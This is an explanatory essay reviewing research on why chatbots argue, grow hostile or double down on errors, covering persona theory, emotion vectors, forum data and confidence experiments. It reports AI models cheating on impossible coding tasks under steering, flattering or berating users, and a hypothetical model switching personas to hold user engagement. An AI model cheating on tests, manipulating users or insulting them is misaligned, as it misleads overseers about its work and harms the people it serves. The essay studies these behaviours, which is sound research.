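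These results fit the persona account well, but researchers did not foresee the first one. Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure code study, asked AI safety researchers to guess its results a week before publication, and few if any guessed right, according to Understanding AI. The persona account deserves less credit for explaining that result afterward than it would for predicting it. The effect disappears when the user asks for bad code, which is stronger evidence because the code is the same in both cases and only what it implies about the writer differs.

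Tice and colleagues, whom Marks and his co-authors cite, found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Arguments between people in the pretraining text might also affect how the assistant behaves.

Chatbots sometimes describe themselves with human details that make no sense for a program. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to reward these claims, but they are easy to explain if the model is continuing text as a character built largely from descriptions of people.

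Researchers can break a model's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. Wang and colleagues found a feature that was unusually active in models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the models behave worse, and suppressing it made them behave better. This suggests that the narrow training brought out a type of character that the models had already learned during pretraining.

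Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. A version of it already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When three open models talked with simulated users about AI consciousness or emotional distress, the pattern gradually weakened and the replies became less like an assistant's. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the replies more like an assistant's again.

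This shows that a model can drift out of character during a conversation, as the worked example assumes. But in the conversation that Understanding AI describes, Qwen 3 32B drifted towards agreement. It first pushed back against the user's dubious ideas, then accepted them and encouraged the user uncritically from then on. So the persona account explains why a chatbot that has started to argue or flatter might continue, but not why it would start arguing in the first place.

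Learning to predict human text can produce a chatbot that argues only if, in that text, people who reply to a contradiction often argue back. This is plausible because a person who accepts a correction often writes nothing more, while a person who rejects it writes back. Forum text would then contain a larger share of rejections than people's actual reactions do, and a model can learn only from the replies that were written. This explanation would need to be checked against real threads.

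### Where the heated tone comes from

Chatbots express emotions that their developers did not clearly train them to express. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful material, though the researchers know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. Training for good play would discourage such panic. The more likely explanation is that the model predicts how a person in the Assistant's position would react.

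"Not plainly rewarded" is a weaker claim than "not rewarded". Raters may like a warm or enthusiastic reply, and training on their ratings could encourage emotional language in general. Distress and panic are harder to explain this way. Anthropic's researchers can also judge Claude's training better than Gemini's.

The most detailed study of what happens inside a model in such cases is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the corresponding stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity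 that represents an emotion such as "angry", "calm" or "obstinate".

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vector for terror became more active as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous, with the rest of the message unchanged. The model also used nearly the same vectors for whoever was speaking, whether the user, the Assistant or a character called "Person 1", and a separate set for the other party. This is what one would expect if the model had learned the vectors from human dialogue and then reused them for the Assistant.

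The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal activity, or subtracting them from it, as it replied. This technique is called steering. Adding "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" made the replies harsher. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made them more sycophantic, and subtracting these three vectors made them less sycophantic but harsher.

In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model disagreed politely and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. When steered by subtracting "calm", it swore, told the user that they were having a mental breakdown and ordered them in capitals to see a psychiatrist. Steering changed its tone, but it rejected the claim both times.

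Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with its base model just before each began a reply, mostly on emotionally difficult prompts. Post-training lowered the activity of the representations for "spiteful", "obstinate", "playful" and "enthusiastic", and raised it for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy". The researchers suggest that training may have moved the Assistant away from both flattery and defensive hostility. When a user complained that its last response had been useless, the finished model replied, "You're right to call that out".

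This fits the idea that a model learns spite and obstinacy from human text and that later training makes them less prominent. But the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did not measure whether the base model held on to more wrong answers. Steering is also an artificial intervention, so its effects may differ from what happens in an ordinary dispute.

None of this shows that a chatbot feels anything. An angry reply is text that expresses anger, and an anger vector is a pattern that represents the concept of anger and influences the text. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns and their effects "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model also has feelings. They point out several differences from human emotion. A model has no heartbeat or hormones, and the vectors they found mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person's mood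 can last through a change of subject. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a Stanford commentary on the study, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about the computations in biological brains.

The emotion a model expresses is not a reliable guide to its internal patterns. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The share of attempts in which it cheated rose from about 5% when they steered it strongly against "desperate" to about 70% when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Yet its writing could remain composed even with "desperate" added. So these patterns may be active even in a chatbot that defends an error politely.

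### What would count against it

The persona account makes testable predictions about arguing. If a chatbot becomes hostile because of what its earlier replies imply about the speaker, then rewriting those replies to give the same wrong answer in a friendly tone should make its next reply friendlier. Attributing the hostile replies to another speaker should have the same effect. A model pretrained on fewer quarrels should also argue less, other things being equal. If these changes made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the account, at least as an explanation of arguing.

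A chatbot that behaved like no person or fictional character would also count against this account, and some cases look like this. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character, perhaps because it had learned both that simple yes-or-no sums are trick questions and that the Assistant is knowledgeable.

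That may be right, but if human behaviour confirms the account and inhuman behaviour is just a poor portrayal, it is hard to see what could refute it. Proponents need to specify in advance which failures come from a lack of ability. Marks and his co-authors admit that it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour supports their model.

Some of their results count against the strongest version of this view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability in tests of this kind. Text prediction alone doesn't explain why the coin would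 favour the outcome the Assistant prefers. Perhaps the Assistant's traits had affected the text the model predicted for other speakers, or perhaps post-training had given the model preferences of its own.

Other researchers have found internal features that exist only after post-training. In one study these made up less than 1% of all features, but some were involved in refusing requests and responding to false information, which are similar to what a chatbot does in a dispute. Marks and his co-authors add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret. If so, current methods would make the inheritance look more complete than it is.

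Marks and colleagues are "overall unsure" how complete their account is. They consider whether post-training might teach a model to switch between personas to pursue a goal that none of the personas has. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might try different characters until one held the user's attention. If a quarrelsome character did, the model could learn to produce one for that reason, even though the character came from human text. They expect that much heavier post-training could make their account less complete, but they had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

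Newer models can also imitate earlier chatbots, because the web now contains many chatbot conversations, including Bing's. Marks and his co-authors think that text about earlier chatbots already influences how current ones behave. A model that argues today could be drawing on people, fictional machines or other chatbots, and we couldn't tell which from its replies alone.

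## Do models pick up hostility from the arguments they read?

The persona account can be right only if people argue back in writing. Linguists and computer scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence about whether they do, mostly without chatbots in mind.

If people argue back, a model could pick up their hostility in two ways. Training on quarrels changes the model's weights, so any effect carries over into every new chat. Or the model may match the tone of the conversation it is in, which leaves its weights unchanged, so the hostility goes away when the user clears the chat. Models learn to match tone during training too, but a model that only matches tone will be polite to a polite user.

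### How people respond to rudeness

People tend to answer rudeness with rudeness. Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci, linguists at Lancaster University, proposed in 2021 that speakers feel pressure to match each other's politeness or rudeness. In *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025) found this pattern in carefully matched sets of both online and face-to-face exchanges. The overall amount of rudeness differed little between the two sets, despite the common belief that people are ruder online. The sets did differ in how rudeness escalated, what third parties did, and how people used sarcasm and repeated each other's words.

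A model trained on online arguments probably doesn't learn a much more hostile version of human conflict than it would from transcripts of in-person arguments. But it could learn that an insult is usually followed by another.

That would explain why a chatbot insults an insulting user, but not why Bing reprimanded the user who asked about the film listing, who had been blunt without being abusive. To explain such cases by imitation, we need to know how people respond when someone merely tells them they are wrong.

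### How often people concede in writing

The best records of people changing their minds in writing come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind replies to the comment that persuaded them with a delta (Δ) and explains why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied more than 18,000 of these discussions in *Winning Arguments*. In most of them the poster did not change their mind, even though they had asked for counterarguments.

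Only about 1% of comments win a delta. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) reports 38,165 deltas for 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, and *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) gives a similar share for 5.8 million replies. The 1% figure makes people look more stubborn than they are, because posters leave most comments unanswered and many comments are addressed to somebody else. In the first collection, posters answered another 504,550 comments without awarding a delta, so about 7% of the comments they answered won one. The 7% figure is better for comparison with a chatbot, which has to answer every message.

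The other 93% of answers were not all rejections. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, point out that a delta is a yes-or-no signal from one person and almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. A poster may accept a point but keep their overall view, or just ask a question.

People probably concede less elsewhere on the web than on ChangeMyView, where posters accept in advance that they may be wrong and moderators enforce rules about the quality of the discussion. But ChangeMyView's users debate opinions, such as whether drivers should be free to choose their own speed. People may concede more easily over a fact they can look up, like today's date.

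How a challenge is worded seems to affect whether it changes someone's mind. Freeborn and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in replies to about 3,000 ChangeMyView posts, then tested which strategies went with a delta, the mark a poster gives a reply that changed their view. Conceding something to the poster best predicted success, followed by showing empathy. Attacking the poster's assumptions and changing the subject both predicted failure. These are correlations, and tactful people may also have better arguments. The imitation explanation could still be tested by challenging a model both bluntly and kindly. If the model learned this pattern from people, it should keep its answer more often when a user says "you are wrong" than when the user makes the same point kindly.

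Long exchanges almost never end in a concession. Tan and colleagues found that challengers who wrote five replies in a back-and-forth with the poster succeeded about once in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded. They reproduce one long exchange, about legalising an old investment scheme called a tontine, in which neither side gave way and both stayed polite.

### Why persuaded people may leave no trace

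Long exchanges rarely end in a concession. People may dig in as an argument goes on, or there may be a selection effect, because people who accept a correction often just stop posting, as suggested earlier.

A little algebra shows how large this effect could be. Let *p* be the share of people whom a correction persuades, *s* the chance that a persuaded person writes to say so, and *t* the chance that an unpersuaded person writes back. The share of concessions among the written replies is then

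*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*)

Suppose that a correction persuades 50 of the 100 people who receive it. If 10 of those 50 post a concession and 40 of the other 50 post a rejection, only 20% of the replies are concessions. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could learn from a forum that people concede one time in five, even though half of them changed their minds.

The effect builds up over a long thread because some of the people who are persuaded leave in each round. By the fifth or sixth round, most of the people still writing remain unpersuaded. Concessions then make up a shrinking share of the text, even if nobody has become more stubborn.

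For a model that only predicts forum text, none of this is a mistake, since people mostly do write rejections. It becomes a problem when a company turns the model into a chatbot. A person on a forum can concede by leaving without replying, but a chatbot has to answer every message, so if it imitates people, it imitates what they write when they choose to reply.

This selection effect is plausible but still needs measuring. We can't measure its strength from ChangeMyView, because posters who stop replying leave no record of what they thought. The effect is probably weaker there than on other forums, since the rules require posters to take part in the discussion and to mark their changes of mind.

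It also isn't clear how well models learn in which situations people concede. Freeborn and colleagues gave two Llama models, already trained as assistants, ChangeMyView discussions that broke off partway and asked how likely the poster was to change their mind. They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the poster awarded a delta and 0 if not. Even after the researchers rescaled the forecasts to fit the data better, both models did slightly worse than always predicting the average rate. But the models had to answer with a number from 1 to 10, and a model may be better at writing a likely reply than at rating how likely that reply is.

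### How much argument the training text contains

Open training collections give only a rough idea of how much of this text a model is trained on. Most of the Dolma collection is web pages, but that category groups forum threads with shops, news sites and all other sites. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) say Twitter posts are widely present in pretraining collections but don't give a share. The companies behind the most popular chatbots disclose even less.

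Even if quarrels made up only a small share of its training data, a model could learn a great deal about them. One per cent of Dolma's three trillion tokens is 30 billion, enough for 300 million posts of 100 tokens each.

Even an exact figure for forums would be of limited use, because many threads contain no disagreement and people also argue in novels, film scripts and the comments under news articles. The imitation explanation depends on how often, across the whole collection, people who are contradicted defend their claim rather than concede. Someone could estimate this by searching an open collection for contradictions and classifying the replies.

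### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested how closely ChatGPT follows the human pattern of answering rudeness with rudeness. They used five heated arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the transcript so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one of the speakers to another. Each new transcript continued with what the people had actually said. They also asked ChatGPT to explain each reply. OpenAI told Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

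Tantucci and Culpeper gave every turn a rudeness score. A stock insulting phrase added 2 points, each insulting or negative word added 1, and aiming the remark at "you" added 1 more. "Idiot" therefore scores 3, and adding a swear word and "you" raises it to 5. They also adjusted for length, giving longer turns higher scores.

| Estimated average | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness score per turn | 1.57 | 1.04 |
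| Insulting or negative words per turn | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Turns with indirect rudeness, such as sarcasm | 9% | 27% |

ChatGPT was less rude than the people by this score, and much of the difference came from swearing. But it was three times as likely as they were to be rude indirectly. For example, when one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, the second man swore at him. In his place, ChatGPT wrote, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

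The score counts only stock phrases and insulting words, so it leaves out this kind of rudeness and may make ChatGPT look milder than it was. In an earlier small study by Culpeper, people tended to find unconventional insults more offensive than conventional ones.

ChatGPT's replies also became ruder as the disputes went on. Its score rose by about 0.08 per turn, or roughly one point over a dozen turns. Its later replies included "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch somebody's car with a key.

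Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a live conversation can gradually override the values a model learned in training. They call this the "AI moral dilemma" and think it has no clear solution, because developers want chatbots to be both humanlike and well behaved. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes further, saying that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

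The prompt makes these conclusions hard to accept. It asked for a particular speaker's most plausible response, which is a request to predict that speaker, even though Tantucci and Culpeper stress that they asked ChatGPT to respond and not to reproduce the conversations. An angry driver's most plausible reply is an angry one, and a novelist could write it without being angry at anyone. ChatGPT's explanations fit this reading. In one, it justified a line by describing what bystanders often do "in real-world confrontations". It also sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the abusive material was for an academic project, which one would expect from a cautious assistant, not an enraged driver.

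The study is therefore good evidence that the model had learned how people quarrel, but weak evidence about how the assistant treats its users. A more direct test is to be rude to the chatbot. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an experiment of this kind by Quan and Chen, who found that ChatGPT 4.0 responded with less engagement to impolite messages than to polite ones, but did not become clearly rude.

The rise over turns may also have a simple explanation. People in face-to-face disputes also get ruder as they go on, so ChatGPT was probably responding to ruder remarks later in each transcript. The statistical model behind the 0.08 figure includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the previous remark, so we can't use it to determine whether hostility accumulated over the conversation or ChatGPT just matched the latest remark each time.

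Tantucci and Culpeper suggest that ChatGPT used sarcasm to retaliate without openly breaking its rules on politeness. Sarcasm was very rare in the human disputes, perhaps because people in the heat of an argument reach for ready-made insults. But those disputes were face-to-face, whereas pretraining text is mostly written. If people are more sarcastic when they argue in writing, ChatGPT may have been imitating them, and its safety training may have had little to do with its sarcasm. Running the same test on a base model, or on online disputes, would help to separate the two explanations.

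In one dispute, ChatGPT predicted more hostility than there was. It predicted that a second driver joining the argument would say "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." She actually said "Excuse me" and then "Could you move please?" The reason may be that people rarely write about bystanders who ask nicely. One case can't show this, but we would expect this kind of error from a model whose training text over-represents people who argue.

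### Training on popular posts from X

To find out whether hostile text changes a model's own behaviour, researchers have to train a model on it. Xing and colleagues ran the closest experiment, naming their hypothesis after "brain rot", a popular term for what too much trivial online content does to people. They took four small open models that were already post-trained, resumed pretraining on posts from Twitter (now X), and then briefly trained each model on example instructions and answers.

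They defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by content. Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the control group trained on posts of more than 100 tokens that had received none. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims or clickbait, and the control group trained on posts it labeled high quality. Its labels matched those of graduate students 76% of the time.

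The models then took a multiple-choice test about what they would do in various situations, and their answers were scored for personality traits from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the scores for Llama 3 8B. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people.

| Trait | No posts from X | Popular short posts | Control: unpopular long posts | Low-quality content | Control: high-quality content |
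|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 25.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 33.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 |

Popular short posts made the model worse than its control group on all four traits. With low-quality content, the model scored higher for psychopathy than its control group but slightly lower for narcissism and Machiavellianism, and it became more agreeable. Popular posts also harmed personality more than low-quality content did across the four models.

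Training on popular posts raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7, while training on control posts, which were long and had no likes, raised it to 39.7, about half as large an increase. Some of the change evidently came from further training on X posts of any kind, and perhaps from further training itself.

The scores also did not rise steadily with the amount of junk. When half of the training posts were popular and short, the psychopathy score was 29.4, lower than in the control group, but at 80% it was 74.1. When junk was defined by low-quality content instead, the score was 9.3 at 80% junk and 46.1 at 100%. Jumps like these suggest that the personality test is noisy, so any single score is weak evidence.

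The damage to other abilities was clearer and hard to undo. Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained on popular posts by training it on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. More pretraining on ordinary web text helped less. The junk had lowered the model's score on science questions by 20 points, and a gap of 17.3 points remained after the best repair. The gap shrank from about 23 points to 9 on a test of finding information in long texts, and from about 27 points to 17.4 on a test of whether the model goes along with harmful requests. The researchers did not report whether the personality scores recovered.

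Unlike the parking study, this experiment tests learning from training text, because the changes appeared in new conversations that contained no posts from X. But it provides little evidence about hostility. Xing and colleagues did not select for angry posts, though they included the personality test partly because other research had found that ranking posts by engagement may amplify hostile emotions. They also trained the models on individual posts rather than threads, so the training data contained few examples of how people react to contradiction. They did not contradict the models after training to see whether they argued. A direct test would train one copy of a model on quarrels and another on friendly exchanges of the same length, then politely tell both that they were wrong.

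The experiment does suggest how poor text could make a model hold on to errors without making it hostile. The Llama model trained on popular posts often answered without reasoning first. When the researchers had it criticise its own failures and try again, it made even more errors. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism, the answers improved over several rounds. Such a model might keep a wrong answer because it can't find the mistake, and would need a user who could explain what was wrong.

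### Matching the present conversation

A chatbot that copies the style of the text it is given can become unpleasant even if its training text wasn't hostile. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured how strongly models copy style. They used film dialogue, radio interviews and everyday conversations written for learners of English, each with two speakers. A model took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn on. The researchers compared the model's lines with the other speaker's previous line, then made the same comparison for the original speaker's lines and for lines picked at random from other conversations.

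They looked at length, common function words such as pronouns and articles, names, and the reuse of words. They measured similarity in length as 1 − |*a* − *b*|/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lines. Two lines of equal length score 1, and a 30-word reply to a 10-word line scores 0.5.

Testing 16 models on three sets of conversations gave 48 comparisons for each feature. The models matched the previous line's length better than random lines did in 39 comparisons, and reused more of its words in 41. They often did both more than the original speakers had, matching length more closely in 30 comparisons and reusing more words in 38.

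Not all of this was copying. The largest Llama base model used few words like "some" and "many", whether or not the previous line contained one. It seemed to match people well on these words because most of the human lines contained none either.

Base models generally matched the previous line more closely than post-trained versions did, although the post-trained versions repeated more names. This agrees with OpenAI's Dave Willner, who called early GPT-4 "a bit of a mirror". But Blevins and colleagues did not measure tone, and their conversations were scripted or at least well-mannered, so we can't infer that a model that copies sentence length also copies contempt.

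The mood of a conversation can also affect a model's judgement. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, had models read long, bleak stories about bullying, betrayal and corruption and then answer multiple-choice questions about right and wrong. Average accuracy fell by 12–31%, and first-person stories had more effect than third-person ones. Stories of bullying and abandonment made the answers more fatalistic, while stories of corruption made them more cynical. In one of their examples, a chatbot that normally advised a bullied student to talk to parents or teachers suggested after such stories that it might be safer "to stop expecting others to help".

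The stories were part of the input, so this is an effect of the conversation, not of training. They did not insult the model or dispute its answers. Gloomy input led to gloomier answers, which makes it more believable that angry input would lead to angrier ones, but this experiment did not test that.

Matching the user doesn't fully explain why Bing's chatbot became much ruder than the person it was talking to. Another result from Blevins and colleagues may help explain it. They compared each model's first line with all five earlier turns and found that, on most measures, it was more like the turns of the speaker whose part the model had taken over than like the other speaker's. People also write more like themselves than like the person they are talking to.

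Blevins and colleagues suspect that models match their input because pretraining documents often have a single author with a consistent style. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that treated the whole conversation as one author's work would have no reason to distinguish the two speakers. The result fits the persona account better. If the same holds for tone, it could explain why a chatbot stays irritable with a user who has stayed calm.

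## Why does a wrong answer tend to stay once the model has written it?

A chatbot's earlier replies affect both what it says next and how it says it. Once it has written a wrong answer, it is more likely to give that answer again. This can happen in a friendly conversation, or within a single reply, before the user has objected to anything.

### Justifying the first word

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues described an early form of the problem in GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. In one set, the model had to say whether a number was prime; in another, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college; and in the third, whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities.

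The models rarely worked out an answer before giving it. Their first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime.

The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new chat, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of them. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added LLaMA2-70B-chat in the published version of the paper, and it rejected 94%. They call the effect snowballing, because one error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

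The right answer to most of these follow-up questions was no, so a model that tended to say no would have done well on them. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have had that tendency, since it wrongly said yes to more than half the senator questions and more than half the flight questions.

In Zhang and colleagues' explanation of snowballing, a model's first word on a hard question is often a guess because the model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token. The guess then stays in the input, and text that begins with "No" usually goes on to give reasons for saying no. They suggest that models answer first because speakers of English and many other languages do. But a person has usually thought about the question before answering, while a model that copies only the word order has not. If this is right, snowballing comes from imitating how people answer questions rather than how they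 argue.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped a lot. The models got every senator question right and made errors on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. When GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained snowballed errors about 95% of the time. Many current models reason before answering without being asked, so the original failure is now less common.

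### Hiding a model's answer from it

The models in that experiment had no chance to reconsider. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models that chance. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, adjusting the difficulty so that the models got about three quarters of the questions right. They then sent a second message inviting the model to answer again.

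In this second step, the researchers either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". People can't forget an answer on request, so nobody could run this experiment on them. The researchers also told the model what another language model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% to 100%. They invented this adviser, so they could choose whether its advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

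The main model tested was Gemma 3 12B, a small model that answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. It changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it, the model never changed its answer.

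Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were due to chance, because a model that answers the same question twice will sometimes give two different answers. Judging from the averages, this happened in about 12% of cases when the model saw neither its first answer nor any advice.

Seeing its first answer also made the model more confident in it. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to its first answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. This probability was 21 percentage points higher on average when the answer was visible, although the answer contained no new information about the city. This effect is called choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions.

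### How far advice should move a model

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much the advice should matter. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. With two options, confidence after contradictory advice should be

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy says the opposite, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when its confidence *p* is below the adviser's accuracy *a*, because then the adviser is more likely to be right.

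When Gemma could not see its first answer, contradictory advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, confidence would fall 43 points instead of 17, enough to change the answer. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have, so the model was overreacting specifically to contradiction.

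Gemma even followed worthless advice when its own answer was hidden. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is guessing, so under Bayes' rule its advice should carry no weight. But Gemma still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. The threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and to 96% for one with 70% accuracy.

The next table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule would give, in percentage points.

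| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 21 too high |
| Agrees | 5 too high | 9 too high |
| Contradicts | 30 too low | 9 too high |

When the model could see its answer and the advice contradicted it, the two biases partly cancelled out, and its confidence was closer to the right level than when the answer was hidden. Hiding the answer removed one bias and left nothing to offset the other, so the 85.0% doesn't show what an open-minded model would do, and the 39.2% shouldn't be read as stubbornness.

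Other models from 2024 and 2025 gave mixed results. This table shows how often each one changed its answer after contradictory advice.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o had a strong choice-supportive bias when nobody disagreed with it. Given blank advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and only 0.7% when it could see them. But when contradicted, it switched nearly every time in both conditions. Kumaran and colleagues think it was so sensitive to contradiction that the bias could have little visible effect. A model can evidently have this bias and still give in to almost any challenge, so the bias alone doesn't produce doubling down.

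### Why this is not just copying

Researchers tested whether a model keeps a visible answer simply by copying it, without looking at the question again. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and in some conversations they replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer 8.8% of the time. If it had been copying, it would have kept both equally often.

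This shows that the model processed the question again, at least when the question was easy. On harder questions, the model may still partly copy the answer already in its context, because it has less knowledge to check that answer against.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the bias arises because text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the conversation, so that the model needed no stored knowledge. The bias was about as large as before, with the model changing 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible.

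The bias disappeared when the second message attributed the first answer to a different language model. The model changed that answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. The opposite pattern would be reasonable, because another model's answer is at least a second opinion, whereas the model's own answer was a single letter that it could have worked out again from the question.

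*Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer. Telling them that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session made them change their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average, though the increase was tiny for some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 points). Models thus seem to give extra weight to text credited to them, whether it supports or opposes their current answer.

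In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang (2025) found that choice-supportive bias varied greatly with how the prompt was written and may be weaker in larger models.

People also show choice-supportive bias, and Kumaran and colleagues note that in people, too, it depends on who made the choice. Text prediction could be a simple explanation for the resemblance. In human writing, someone who says "My answer is b" will usually still say b a few lines later, but may well disagree with another person's answer. A model that has learned this pattern should stick to its own visible answers and change other people's more readily. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because every model tested had been through post-training. Kumaran and colleagues suggest repeating it on models without RLHF.

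### What a model's stated confidence measures

Those experiments measured confidence by the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. Stated confidence seems to measure something different. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models a question and then asked how confident they were. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The earlier prompts had not mentioned this choice.

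Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Suppose we pick one right and one wrong answer at random and guess that the one with the higher stated confidence is right. For the four models that did not reason before answering, we would be correct 51–68% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the confidence scale, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Token probabilities did better, at 62–80%.

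The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When the models chose their confidence from a list of labels, the median gap was 13 percentage points. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap. In two Gemma models, internal activity just after the answer, before the model was asked whether to commit to it, already predicted that decision.

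Kumaran's experiment links a model's stated confidence to committing to an answer. So when Bing's chatbot said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022, that may have been a better sign of whether it would keep the answer than of whether the answer was right. But nobody argued with the models in the experiment, so the link might not extend to resisting a challenge.

### The same error in the user's message and in the model's reply

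A model may keep its error because it cannot recognise it, or because it can but does not. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by inserting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the error is "The answer is 3". The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

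Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

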